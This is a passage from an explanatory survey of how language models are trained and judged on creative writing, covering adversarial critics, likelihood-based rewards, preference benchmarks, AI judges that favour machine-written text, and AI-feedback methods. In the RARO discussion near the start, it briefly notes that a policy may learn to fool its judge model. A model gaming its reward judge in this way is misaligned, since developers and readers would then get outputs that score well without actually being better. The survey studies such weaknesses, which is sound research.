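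| Iterative DPO | 5.1% | 66.5 |
| Reward based on the likelihood of the human poem | 3.9% | 55.4 |
| RARO | 25.0% | 77.3 |

Iterative DPO treats the human poem as preferred and one of the model's own as rejected, then repeats the process with new poems for up to three rounds. RARO's 25.0% win rate is 64 wins out of 256, compared with 15 for fine-tuning. That gap is much too large to come from the choice of test poems. RARO's win rate also rose with model size, from 7.8% with 1.5 billion parameters to 17.2% with 3 billion and 25.0% with 7 billion.

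But GPT-5 made all of these judgements. A policy that has learned to fool one language model may have picked up features that language models in general rate highly, so the result doesn't show that people would like the poems more. GPT-5 had also written the requests and was instructed to consider how well a poem fulfilled its request as well as its literary quality, but the human poets had never seen the requests.

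The critic's own judgement is also open to doubt. Cai and colleagues had the critic run a knockout tournament among several of the policy's answers to each question. On mathematics, a tournament of 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 58% to 68%. On poetry, the win rate stayed at 25.0%, although the average score rose by about two points. Evidently, a critic that can tell human poems from the policy's can't necessarily pick the policy's best one. In the paper's example of the critic's reasoning, about two poems on remembering the dead, the critic writes that the second poem relates directly to the *Titanic* disaster, but later that it doesn't explicitly use tragedy.

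It is also unclear which parts of RARO matter for poems, because the researchers removed parts one at a time only in mathematics, with the smallest model:

| Version | Accuracy on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives no written reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

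For poetry, Cai and colleagues varied only how much weight the combined update gives to the policy. Training was less steady than on mathematics. The policy's and critic's rewards oscillated, and so did the results on poems held back to check progress, though those results improved overall. They say future work needs to establish whether these swings reflect several equally valid styles of poetry or a fault in the training.

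### Making the real next chapter likelier

The weakest trained model in the poetry table learned from a simpler reward that needs no critic. The policy reasons about the request, and training rewards the reasoning if it makes the human poem more probable. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, had more success using this kind of reward for novels.

The researchers bought 30 books published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them, and used 22 for training. For each chapter to be planned, the model being trained receives an outline of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A fixed copy of the original model then calculates how probable the real next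 chapter is with and without the plan.

The measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among at each step. The improvement is

I = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it) × 100

The policy earns nothing if I is below 0.05, 0.5 if it is from 0.05 to 1, 0.9 if it is from 1 to 2, and 1 if it is 2 or more. If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20.0 to 19.7, I is 1.5 and the reward is 0.9. This small gain compounds across tokens, making the real text of a 2,000-token chapter more than ten trillion times as likely.

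After training, the unchanged copy wrote new chapters from the policy's plans. People who work in creative writing compared these chapters with ones from other versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The figures below are Bradley–Terry estimates of how often these readers would prefer the chapters written from the trained policy's plans.

| Compared with | Overall | Creativity |
|---|---|---|
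| A model fine-tuned on the chapters | 90.0% | 84.2% |
| The original model without a plan | 76.5% | 81.2% |
| The original model with its own untrained plan | 64.7% | 70.6% |

The last row is the fairest test of the reward, since both sides had plans. But each comparison covered only 20 pairs of chapters, with one judgement per pair, so readers with no preference could easily have produced a figure of 65% by chance. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the judges preferred the untrained planner for creativity and language. Across 60 judgements, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with people's preferences, so the reward contains some information about quality but misses most of it.

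In early trials, readers almost always preferred the real chapters, so Gurung and Lapata stopped including them. The fine-tuned model did badly because it repeated itself, which they attribute to the small number of books.

The synopsis may explain why this reward did better on novels than on poems. It averaged 7.4% of the chapter's length and described what would happen, so a sensible plan could anticipate much of the real text. Many good poems could satisfy a one-line request for a poem about frost, and reasoning that leads to an excellent one may not help predict the one in the collection. The studies also used different judges and baselines, so this explanation is a guess.

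### Does the reward only measure resemblance?

A reward learned from admired work seems to measure how closely new work resembles the examples. If so, it can't favour the kind of creativity that Boden considers deepest, which changes a style instead of working within it. If the collection contained only rhymed poems, for example, a critic would quickly learn to classify any unrhymed poem as the policy's work, however good it was, but would classify a flawless pastiche of a poem in the collection as admired work.

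The theory supports this objection. In the formula derived above, a poem that no human writer in the collection would produce has the lowest possible reward. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes GAIL's discriminator as learning a measure of similarity between policy and expert. The likelihood reward depends even more directly on existing text. A plan that takes the story in a better direction than the novelist did makes the real chapter less probable and receives no reward.

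One reply is that the policy has to resemble the whole collection, not any single work in it. If 5% of admired poems break with the conventions of the rest, a policy that always followed those conventions would not match the collection. The reward can even discourage the policy from repeating a success. Suppose the policy starts using the receipt image in 90% of its frost poems, while people use it in 4%. A critic trained on many pairs can learn that a poem with the image has about a 96% chance of coming from the policy, and the policy then stops being rewarded for using it. But a critic that compares one pair at a time would have trouble detecting a policy that never breaks with convention, because each conventional poem, taken alone, looks like a person's work.

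A second reply is that the effect depends on what the critic learns to recognise. If it learns that human poets choose precise details and avoid stock phrases, a poem in an entirely new form could still do well. But it might instead learn that they use odd line breaks, which would also help it identify the human poem. Cai and colleagues say they can't extract a stable, readable set of criteria from the critic. Gurung and Lapata offer slight evidence that such training need not make writing more derivative. About 77% of the three-word sequences in the trained planner's chapters did not appear in the story material it was given, nearly the same as before training. This rules out more copying from the prompt, but is little evidence of whether the stories were original.

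The objection also matters less for a model that writes much worse than the people in the collection. If its frost poems nearly always mention a blanket of white, writing more like a good human poet would make its work more original by most readers' standards. A win rate of 25%, even from a lenient judge, leaves plenty of room for this kind of improvement.

None of these replies helps when the policy writes something better than the human example. In RARO, a critic that chooses the policy's better poem gets a reward of 0, but would have got 1 for choosing the worse human poem. Training therefore discourages the critic from choosing the better poem when the policy has successfully departed from the human examples. In RLHF, a person who has never seen anything like the new poem can still prefer it, and the reward model can learn from that choice. Developers could combine the methods by using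 admired work to bring the policy close to good human writing and then asking readers to compare its outputs.

A developer could also test the objection directly by training a critic only on poems published before a certain date, then having it rate skilful pastiches of those poems against admired later poems that broke with earlier styles. If the critic consistently rated the pastiches higher, that would be strong evidence that it had learned to reward resemblance to the older poems. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Gurung and Lapata report a test of this kind.

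## How well reward models and model judges predict readers' choices

Developers can test a reward model by setting aside some of the readers' choices before training and counting how many the trained model predicts. The same test works for a general-purpose model that is simply asked which story is better.

### Accuracy and its ceiling

*Accuracy* is the share of these held-out comparisons in which the model picks the text that people preferred. Random guessing between two texts gives an accuracy of 50%.

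Disagreement among readers keeps even the best possible model below 100% accuracy, as disagreement among listeners did in the MusicRL study. If 70% of readers prefer the same story in each pair, and each label records one reader's choice, the highest possible accuracy is 70%. It rises to 78% if each label is the majority choice of three readers, and to nearly 100% with hundreds of readers.

The same accuracy can be excellent on one set of labels and mediocre on another. Researchers tend to drop pairs that readers found nearly equal, which raises accuracy because the remaining pairs are easier to predict.

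### Votes on a story forum

*LitBench* takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories written by people in 2023 or later, and its training set has 43,827 pairs from earlier years. Every story has at least ten votes, and the winner of each pair leads by at least a quarter of its own vote count.

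Raw vote counts are misleading because a story posted soon after the prompt has longer to collect votes. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also the later one. For example, they would keep a pair in which an evening story had 200 votes and a morning story had 120, but discard it if the counts were reversed, since the morning story's lead might come from its extra time.

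The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a program that always chose the longer story would have scored 65%. The researchers grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed pairs from each group until the longer story won half the time. For example, if the longer story won 650 and lost 350 of the pairs that differed by about 100 words, they would remove 300 of the 650.

To see whether the corrections mattered, they trained small reward models on less carefully filtered data and tested them on the corrected pairs. Without the correction for posting time, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs. With that correction but not the one for length, accuracy levelled off at about 70%, even with 1.03 million pairs, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

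The main results compare reward models trained on the corrected pairs with model judges, which had no special training:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained Bradley–Terry reward model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Trained generative reward model that answers only "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Trained generative reward model that writes its reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 73% |
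| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, as judge | 58% |

Training made a bigger difference than size. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters did little better than chance as a judge, but after training on the votes, a model of that size beat much larger ones. The trained models had an advantage because they had seen thousands of examples of what this forum's readers preferred. The researchers tried to improve the judges' results by testing six sets of instructions, and in three of them they asked which story would get more votes on Reddit.

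The researchers trained a small network to break each pair of stories down into 32 features, and a simple formula using these features predicted 61% of readers' choices. Winning stories tended to have detailed inner thoughts, storytelling that refers to itself, or witty dialogue. Sustained first-person narration was the feature most strongly linked with losing. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they found that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. They acknowledge that votes may also reflect an author's reputation or the forum's social dynamics, so a model trained on them has learned what wins votes on r/WritingPrompts, which is only partly creativity.

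The test pairs also differ from those in training, because they contain stories by different people, whereas during training the reward model has to compare stories by a single policy. In a test closer to training, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then paired the stories that their best reward model scored highest and lowest. Ten to thirteen crowd workers judged each pair and chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

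This result only weakly supports *LitBench*'s claim that the reward model works on machine-written stories, because the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest to tell apart. The figure may be low because the stories were about equally good, or because the crowd workers wanted something different from Reddit's voters. If the workers split 60 to 40 on a typical pair, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would agree with them only 60% of the time, and 56.4% is not far below that. But the reward model would then be separating stories that readers find about equally good.

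### Trained raters and matched pairs

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group and the research community M-A-P that uses trained raters instead of forum votes. The benchmark tests whether models can still predict preferences once obvious mistakes are removed. The paper came out in October 2025 and was revised in January 2026.

WritingPreferenceBench is a benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses to writing prompts. The prompts came from 51 categories, including poems, fairy tales, product manuals and meeting minutes. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and a filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven raters, each with eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). The researchers kept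 a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on which response was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

They tested four scalar reward models, which output only a number, 14 model judges, and three generative reward models from a family called RM-R1, which write out their reasoning before choosing. The scalar models averaged 52.7% across the two languages and the judges 53.9%:

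| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models (range of four) | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| Model judges (range of 14) | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The abstract reports that generative reward models achieve 81.8%, but that figure comes from one model in one language. The other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, about the same as the better scalar models and judges. The high score still shows that the raters' choices contain a pattern a model can find, so noisy labels can't be the main reason the other models did badly.

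Length may be part of that pattern. *Beyond Correctness* describes the pairs as matched for length, yet the preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so a minority of very long responses accounts for much of the gap between the averages. The paper doesn't report how often the longer response in a pair was the preferred one.

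The results table also seems to contain an error. The English rows for two scalar models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, are identical in seven of the eight genres and differ by one percentage point in the other. Two different models would almost never produce such similar results, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The January 2026 revision still contains both rows. Leaving one out raises the scalar average only from 52.7% to 53.5%, so the main finding still holds. The claim that larger scalar models do no better is less secure, because the 27-billion-parameter model in that comparison is one of the two with doubtful English results.

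The averages are near 50%, but there are real differences between models. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the English pairs, far above what guessing would produce over 1,200 comparisons. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, which is unlikely to be bad luck, so it may have tended to prefer writing that the raters disliked.

The differences between genres are less reliable. The researchers call the models unstable because their scores vary widely between genres. AceMath-7B, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that there were only about eleven poetry pairs and that 18.2% means two right out of eleven. With so many models and several genres this small, a few extreme scores would turn up by chance.

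The judges in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have since appeared, and they may predict readers better.

### From one kind of judgement to another

*LitBench*'s best reward models were trained on votes from the same forum that supplied its test data. The scalar models in WritingPreferenceBench were not trained on its raters' scores, and one of them, AceMath-7B, was designed for mathematics. Researchers need to test a reward model on a different kind of judgement from those it was trained on to find out what it has learned about writing in general.

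Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, learned a reward from professional editing. In an earlier project, expert writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs by AI models, making about eight changes to each. The researchers treated the edited version as better than the draft and trained their Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 such pairs, together with quality scores from 1 to 10. They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five sources. The *LitBench* researchers later ran their own best model on the same sources:

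| Source | Texts compared | Judges | Trained on edits | Trained on Reddit votes | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | Experts | 99.8% | 50.2% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | AI and AI, human and AI | Experts | 80.6% | 47.2% | 56.2% |
| LAMP-test | AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 47.8% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Human and human | Experts | 67.3% | 66.8% | 47.7% |
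| LM Arena | AI and AI | Crowd | 51.0% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

The model trained on Reddit votes did well only on Style Mimic, where people wrote both passages, as in its training data. It could not distinguish an AI draft from an expert's improved version. The model trained on edits predicted the experts' judgements much better, but it did no better than chance on the crowd's. The researchers report 74.3% accuracy for this model, averaged across the five results. This average gives the 144 comparisons in Art or Artifice the same total weight as the 1,959 in LM Arena. Weighting every comparison equally gives about 70%.

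Nine professional writers then tested the edit-trained reward model on new material. An AI editor produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. The writers ranked only the draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward. The highest-reward revision had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of pairs.

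The reward model also predicted writers' preferences better when the gap between its scores was larger. When two versions differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. A developer could therefore ignore small gaps, which GRPO would otherwise magnify. This result is much more encouraging than the 56.4% for machine-written stories in *LitBench*. But the AI editor and the reward model learned from the same collection of expert edits, so the writers were judging the kind of improvement that the reward model was best at recognizing.

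### A preference for machine-written text

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, so it chose the AI passage over the human one more than nine times out of ten. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, scored 100%, which shows that the experts always preferred the human passage. Pangram doesn't assess quality, yet it scored 65.0% over the five sources, ahead of o3 (64.3%) and GPT-4o (40.9%). On Style Mimic, which had no AI text to detect, it scored 47.3%. The edit-trained reward model's near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror may therefore come more from recognising AI text than from recognising good writing.

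*StoryAlign* found the same preference for AI text with a different test. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 groups of four stories, one preferred and three rejected, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four language models first ranked the AI-written stories. A person checked the result if the rankings broadly agreed, and people ranked the stories instead if the rankings differed strongly. Some groups also include a human-written story, which is the preferred one in those groups.

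GPT-4o was the best existing model, picking the preferred story over three rejected ones 66.3% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to about 86% accuracy on pairs if the three rejected stories have equal scores. These results may overstate the model judges' accuracy, because other language models proposed many of the labels, and a person checking a proposed label may accept it too readily. The scalar reward models ranged from 15% to 50%. Most models did much worse when a person had written the preferred story.

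The Writing Quality Reward Model scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing, despite its success at predicting expert judgements. It was trained on edits to paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, so it may have learned little about plot or character.

*StoryAlign* introduces StoryReward, a reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. Some 30,000 of these paired a human story with an AI rewrite that had a deliberate flaw, such as a worse ending. Another 6,000 used readership figures from the Chinese website Douban, and a language model chose the winner in roughly half of all the pairs. The better version of StoryReward scored 75.0% and did well on human stories, as might be expected, since the human text won in thousands of its training pairs.

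A further test gives stronger evidence that StoryReward is useful. It compared stories by a single model, as training would. A Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. StoryReward's top pick ranked above that of Skywork-Reward-27B, a general-purpose reward model, 72% of the time and below it 25% of the time. The team reported this kind of test only for scalar reward models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have picked better stories.

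A judge can favour AI text and still predict readers' choices correctly. The ordinary readers in the imitation study, for example, preferred GPT-4o's prompted passages to those of trained writers. But *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) found that a model judge favoured AI text when readers had no preference. The people and the judge rated 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 stories by five language models, without knowing who had written them.

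People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. In GRPO, when all the outputs in a group get the same score, each has an advantage of zero, so a policy could learn nothing about creativity from this judge.

For the human stories, Tutone and colleagues compared how the two sets of ratings ranked the stories, using a rank correlation called *Kendall's tau*. It is the share of pairs that both sets order the same way, minus the share that they order in opposite ways. For creativity, tau was 0.23. Ignoring ties, this means the judge and the people agreed on which of two stories was more creative about 62% of the time, which is in the same range as many of the accuracies above. However, ties must have been very common,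 because the average rating was 4.90.

The judge's scores correlated most with people's ratings for elaboration, meaning how detailed a story is (0.31), and hardly at all for surprise (0.01). The judge's creativity scores also followed its own elaboration scores most closely and had no correlation with its surprise scores. In people's ratings, creativity was most closely linked with qualities such as novelty, surprise and value, much as in Boden's definition. The judge seems to have treated richly detailed stories as creative ones. Noise in people's ratings limits how high their correlations with the judge's scores could be, but it would explain the large gap between elaboration and surprise only if people also disagreed far more about surprise.

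The study also tested the Creativity Index, a formula that scores a text by how little it overlaps with existing writing. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was only 0.07, so it is not a substitute for the judge.

### Whether written reasoning helps

A generative reward model can write an assessment of both stories before it chooses. In *LitBench*, this lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Ying and colleagues instead conclude from WritingPreferenceBench that successful models of taste may need to reason before they decide.

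*LitBench* gives stronger evidence about the effect of written reasoning because it compared models trained on the same pairs, with and without reasoning. WritingPreferenceBench compared finished models that differ in many other ways, including their training data. All three RM-R1 models write out their reasoning, but the two with 7 billion parameters scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English, a gap that reasoning can't explain. Among the 14 judges, the reasoning models did no better than the others.

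One possible cause of the conflict is that the benchmarks contain different kinds of text. WritingPreferenceBench contains only machine-written responses, and its raters were told to mark down faults such as starting every paragraph with a subheading or using "quantum" outside science. These faults are easy to name, so a model that lists strengths and weaknesses may well find them. People wrote the stories in LitBench, and a joke or a twist often decides the vote. It is harder to explain why one joke is funnier than another, so a model that has to give reasons may judge the stories on something easier to describe.

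Trained raters labelled the writing using a written rubric, which a model can partly reconstruct by reasoning about what makes writing good. Reddit's voters had no rubric and gave no reasons for their votes.

The models also learned to reason differently. The one in *LitBench* imitated explanations by GPT-4.1, which agrees with the voters only 70% of the time. RM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that ends in the right verdict. But this difference can't be the whole explanation either. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model on *LitBench*. It scored 65.1%, while the model that had imitated GPT-4.1 scored 72%, though RM-R1 had no special training on the forum's votes and the other model did.

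The amount of training data may matter as well. Explanations helped when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on only 1,000 edited pairs. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 57.6% without explanations, 67.3% when it learned to write one with its verdict, and 70.2% when it read them during training but never had to write any. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning why one text is better, not from writing out the reasons. A model trained on 43,827 pairs, as in *LitBench*, may be able to learn more of this from the choices alone. No study has yet varied the texts, the labels and the type of reasoning one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

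In October 2026, Li and colleagues pointed out another weakness of reasoning models. With only two possible answers, a model can write a poor critique and still choose correctly half the time by luck, and training that rewards only the verdict reinforces the poor critique along with it. Their method, EnGRICH, uses human critiques to reward the reasons as well. From about 12,000 comparisons with critiques, a second model learns to list the points that a good assessment of a given pair should make. It then checks whether the reward model's critique covers each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. The score for the critique is

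q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number missing and e the number of errors. Suppose there are five points. A critique that covers four and omits one scores 8/9, or 0.89. One that covers one, omits two and gets two wrong scores 2/8, or 0.25. The reward is 1 plus a weight times q if the verdict is right, and 0 if it is wrong, so a good critique can't make up for a bad choice. At a weight of 0.5, the two critiques would earn 1.44 and 1.13 if both chose the right story. The second model also applies what it has learned to 48,000 comparisons without human critiques, some of which come from *LitBench*'s training set.

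For Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, the results on writing were:

| Training | *LitBench* | Crowd votes on writing (LM Arena) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| DPO | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% |

Rewarding the critiques helped more than rewarding verdicts alone, though on *LitBench* it was only slightly better than DPO. The result on LM Arena is more notable, since the models trained on edits and on Reddit votes scored only 51% and 54% there. On *LitBench*, EnGRICH still scores well below the 78% that a smaller model reached by training only on Reddit votes, perhaps because EnGRICH's training data also covered mathematics, code and safety, and its human critiques came from a general-purpose collection.

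Li and colleagues also measured how often a correct verdict came with an unreliable critique, meaning one that shared at most half of a human critic's main arguments. They used general requests, and GPT-5.5 compared the critiques. The share of correct verdicts with an unreliable critique was 26% without the reward for critiques and 17% with it. Even with the reward, a developer who reads the critique to find out why the model preferred one answer would get a poor account of the reasons for about one in six correct verdicts.

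## Using AI feedback in place of human judges

A judge that predicts readers' choices only 70% of the time may still be useful, because it can read every poem a policy writes during training, and people can't. Developers who use AI feedback (RLAIF) can get it in several ways:

- **Labelling comparisons.** A model reads two poems about frost and picks one. Developers train a reward model on thousands of such choices, as in RLHF.
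- **Scoring during training.** A model judge reads each new poem as the policy writes it, and its score serves directly as the reward.
- **Scoring against a rubric.** The judge checks each poem against a list of criteria, and the reward depends on which ones it meets.
- **Criticising drafts.** A model writes a poem, criticises it and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the new version. This is supervised learning, but the judgement still comes from a model.

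### Constitutional AI and the first comparison with human labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used self-criticism and AI-labelled comparisons to make a chatbot less harmful. They wrote around ten principles, which they called a constitution and admitted choosing in a fairly ad hoc way. They gave a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The chatbot answered, then several times criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions.

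That model then wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the better answer in each pair according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and human labels for helpfulness, then used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. But the workers who labelled the earlier human data had rewarded evasive answers, while those who judged the new models were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in instructions. The clearer benefit was that developers could change what the model was trained to do by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

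Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two sources of labels directly. The researchers, at Google, trained one reward model on human choices and another on choices by PaLM 2 Large, then used each to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. The labelling model saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its two answers because the order influenced its choice. People then judged the trained models:

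| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| Direct scoring preferred to supervised fine-tuning | 74% | 66% |

On a third task, people rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for fine-tuning alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

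For direct scoring, the judge rates each output from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. Using the probabilities can separate two outputs that would both get a 7 if the judge had to choose a single whole number. The researchers then rescale the score to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

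Neither study tested creative writing. A judge can check a summary against the original post, and Anthropic gave its judge principles describing what to look for, but there is less to check a poem against.

### Teaching a small model to write greetings

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, EMNLP, November 2025) compares two ways of getting the training reward from AI models. The team, mostly at Baidu, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as New Year, a new car or an operation.

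The first approach labels comparisons through a debate between AI agents. One agent finds similar greetings in a store of 23,442 popular ones. A second lists a greeting's merits, a third lists its faults, a fourth weighs the two lists, and a fifth checks the reasoning and can overturn the verdict. When a greeting wished for surgery "as gentle and smooth as a spring breeze", one agent praised the poetic image and another objected that it made light of an operation. The debates produced 7,896 pairs, and the team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 80% of them.

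The second approach produces a better prompt for a model judge. A *generator* writes deliberately poor greetings that are hard to recognise as poor, and a *detector* labels each one good or bad. Both follow written strategies. The detector's first strategy was to check for sincere feeling instead of stock phrases. If the detector catches a bad greeting, the generator looks for subtler faults. The system revises the detector's strategy when the detector misses a bad greeting or gets a greeting with a known label wrong. The finished detector gives each of the policy's greetings a reward of 1 or 0.

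To test both approaches, the researchers used 1,000 greetings that users had often clicked on and copied and 1,000 that had attracted less interest. The debate classified 87.6% correctly and the detector 85.5%. The detector was lenient, accepting 977 of the popular greetings but also about 267 of the unpopular ones. The debate's verdict depended heavily on which arguments the judge had read. Without the agent that lists merits, it accepted only 74 of the popular greetings, and without the agent that lists faults, it accepted almost every greeting.

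Trained evaluators then rated the policies' greetings from 1 to 3 on five qualities, including creativity. A greeting counted as acceptable if its weighted average score was at least 2.

| Training | Acceptable, popular occasions | Acceptable, ordinary occasions | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% | 1.96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.0% | 86.2% | 2.37 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% | 2.42 |
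| Fine-tuning, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% | 2.35 |
| Judge only | 95.0% | 92.4% | 2.65 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge is the better source of reward, but when both approaches followed fine-tuning, the reward model did slightly better in every column. The judge did better only without fine-tuning, where there was no reward model result to compare because its training didn't converge. Judging by the percentages, each condition had about 500 greetings, so the gap between 95.0% and 94.6% is probably two greetings. The difference in creativity is larger, but it may come from skipping fine-tuning, since the policy trained with the judge wrote much less creative greetings when it was fine-tuned first. Fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate existing greetings, which may have made it more conventional.

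People's preferences still shaped the AI feedback, because greetings went into the store based on what people clicked and copied. Clicks and copying are an imperfect guide to creativity, since people may well copy a safe greeting more often than a strange one.

### Comparing outputs within a group

GRPO needs a separate score for each output, which a judge that compares two texts doesn't directly give. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore picks one output in each group at random as a reference, and gives every other output +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 if not. It uses these numbers directly as the advantages.

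Suppose a policy writes four poems, which the judge would rank A, B, C and D from best to worst. If B is the reference, A gets +1 and C and D get −1. Averaged over the possible references, A gets +1, B gets +1/3, C gets −1/3 and D gets −1. The average reward depends only on a poem's rank, so a small improvement that lifts a poem one place raises its reward as much as a large improvement that also lifts it one place. If nearly all the outputs beat the reference, or nearly all lose to it, the system discards the group because the reference was probably unusual.

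The judge is a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, which the Alibaba team trained on about 10,000 pairs. It writes criteria for each pair, then a critique, then two scores. On two sets of Chinese writing, it correctly predicted 57.5% and 54.8% of preferences. A scalar reward model trained on the team's full set of 200,000 pairs did better, at 64.7% and 62.8%.

Yet training with the less accurate judge seems to have produced better writing. On 166 prompts, people preferred the policy trained with this judge to the fine-tuned model it started from 47 times and preferred the fine-tuned model 13 times, with 106 ties. Against a policy trained with the scalar model, it won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. The team's automatic scores show a much larger difference when training started from a model without fine-tuning, because the policy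 trained with the scalar model drifted into largely unreadable text. In both cases, the researchers changed the update rule as well as the judge, so they can't tell which change helped.

### Learning from screenwriters and other models

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), another Alibaba paper, uses the same random reference to train a story-writing model. Its system, RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling), has a generative reward model that compares two possible continuations of a story, given the character profiles, the plot so far and an outline. The reward model writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement before choosing one.

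Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories without giving reasons. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each pair in both orders and explain its choice. They kept about 1,400 pairs on which its choice matched the screenwriters' both times, and fine-tuned their own judge model on the explanations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others where several models agreed in both orders. The reward was +1 for choosing the labelled story and −1 for choosing the other. But an appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, so it isn't clear how much of it came from screenwriters.

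*Entropy-based reward shaping* changes how much each verdict counts. Entropy here measures how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote. Verdicts with entropy above the median for the batch count as unsure, and the rest as confident. The last column below shows the advantages when a group contains one verdict of each kind:

| Verdict | Reward | Weight | Shaped reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
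| Right and confident | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.63 |
| Right but unsure | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.63 |
| Wrong but confident | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.38 |
| Wrong and unsure | −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.88 |

Training then concentrates on confident mistakes, which suggest a systematic error, and on correct answers that the model could easily have got wrong. When every verdict in a group is right, ordinary GRPO would give them all an advantage of zero, but the weights can lead training to make some of these correct verdicts less likely. With two confident and two unsure verdicts, for example, the shaped rewards average 1, so the confident ones get an advantage of −0.5.

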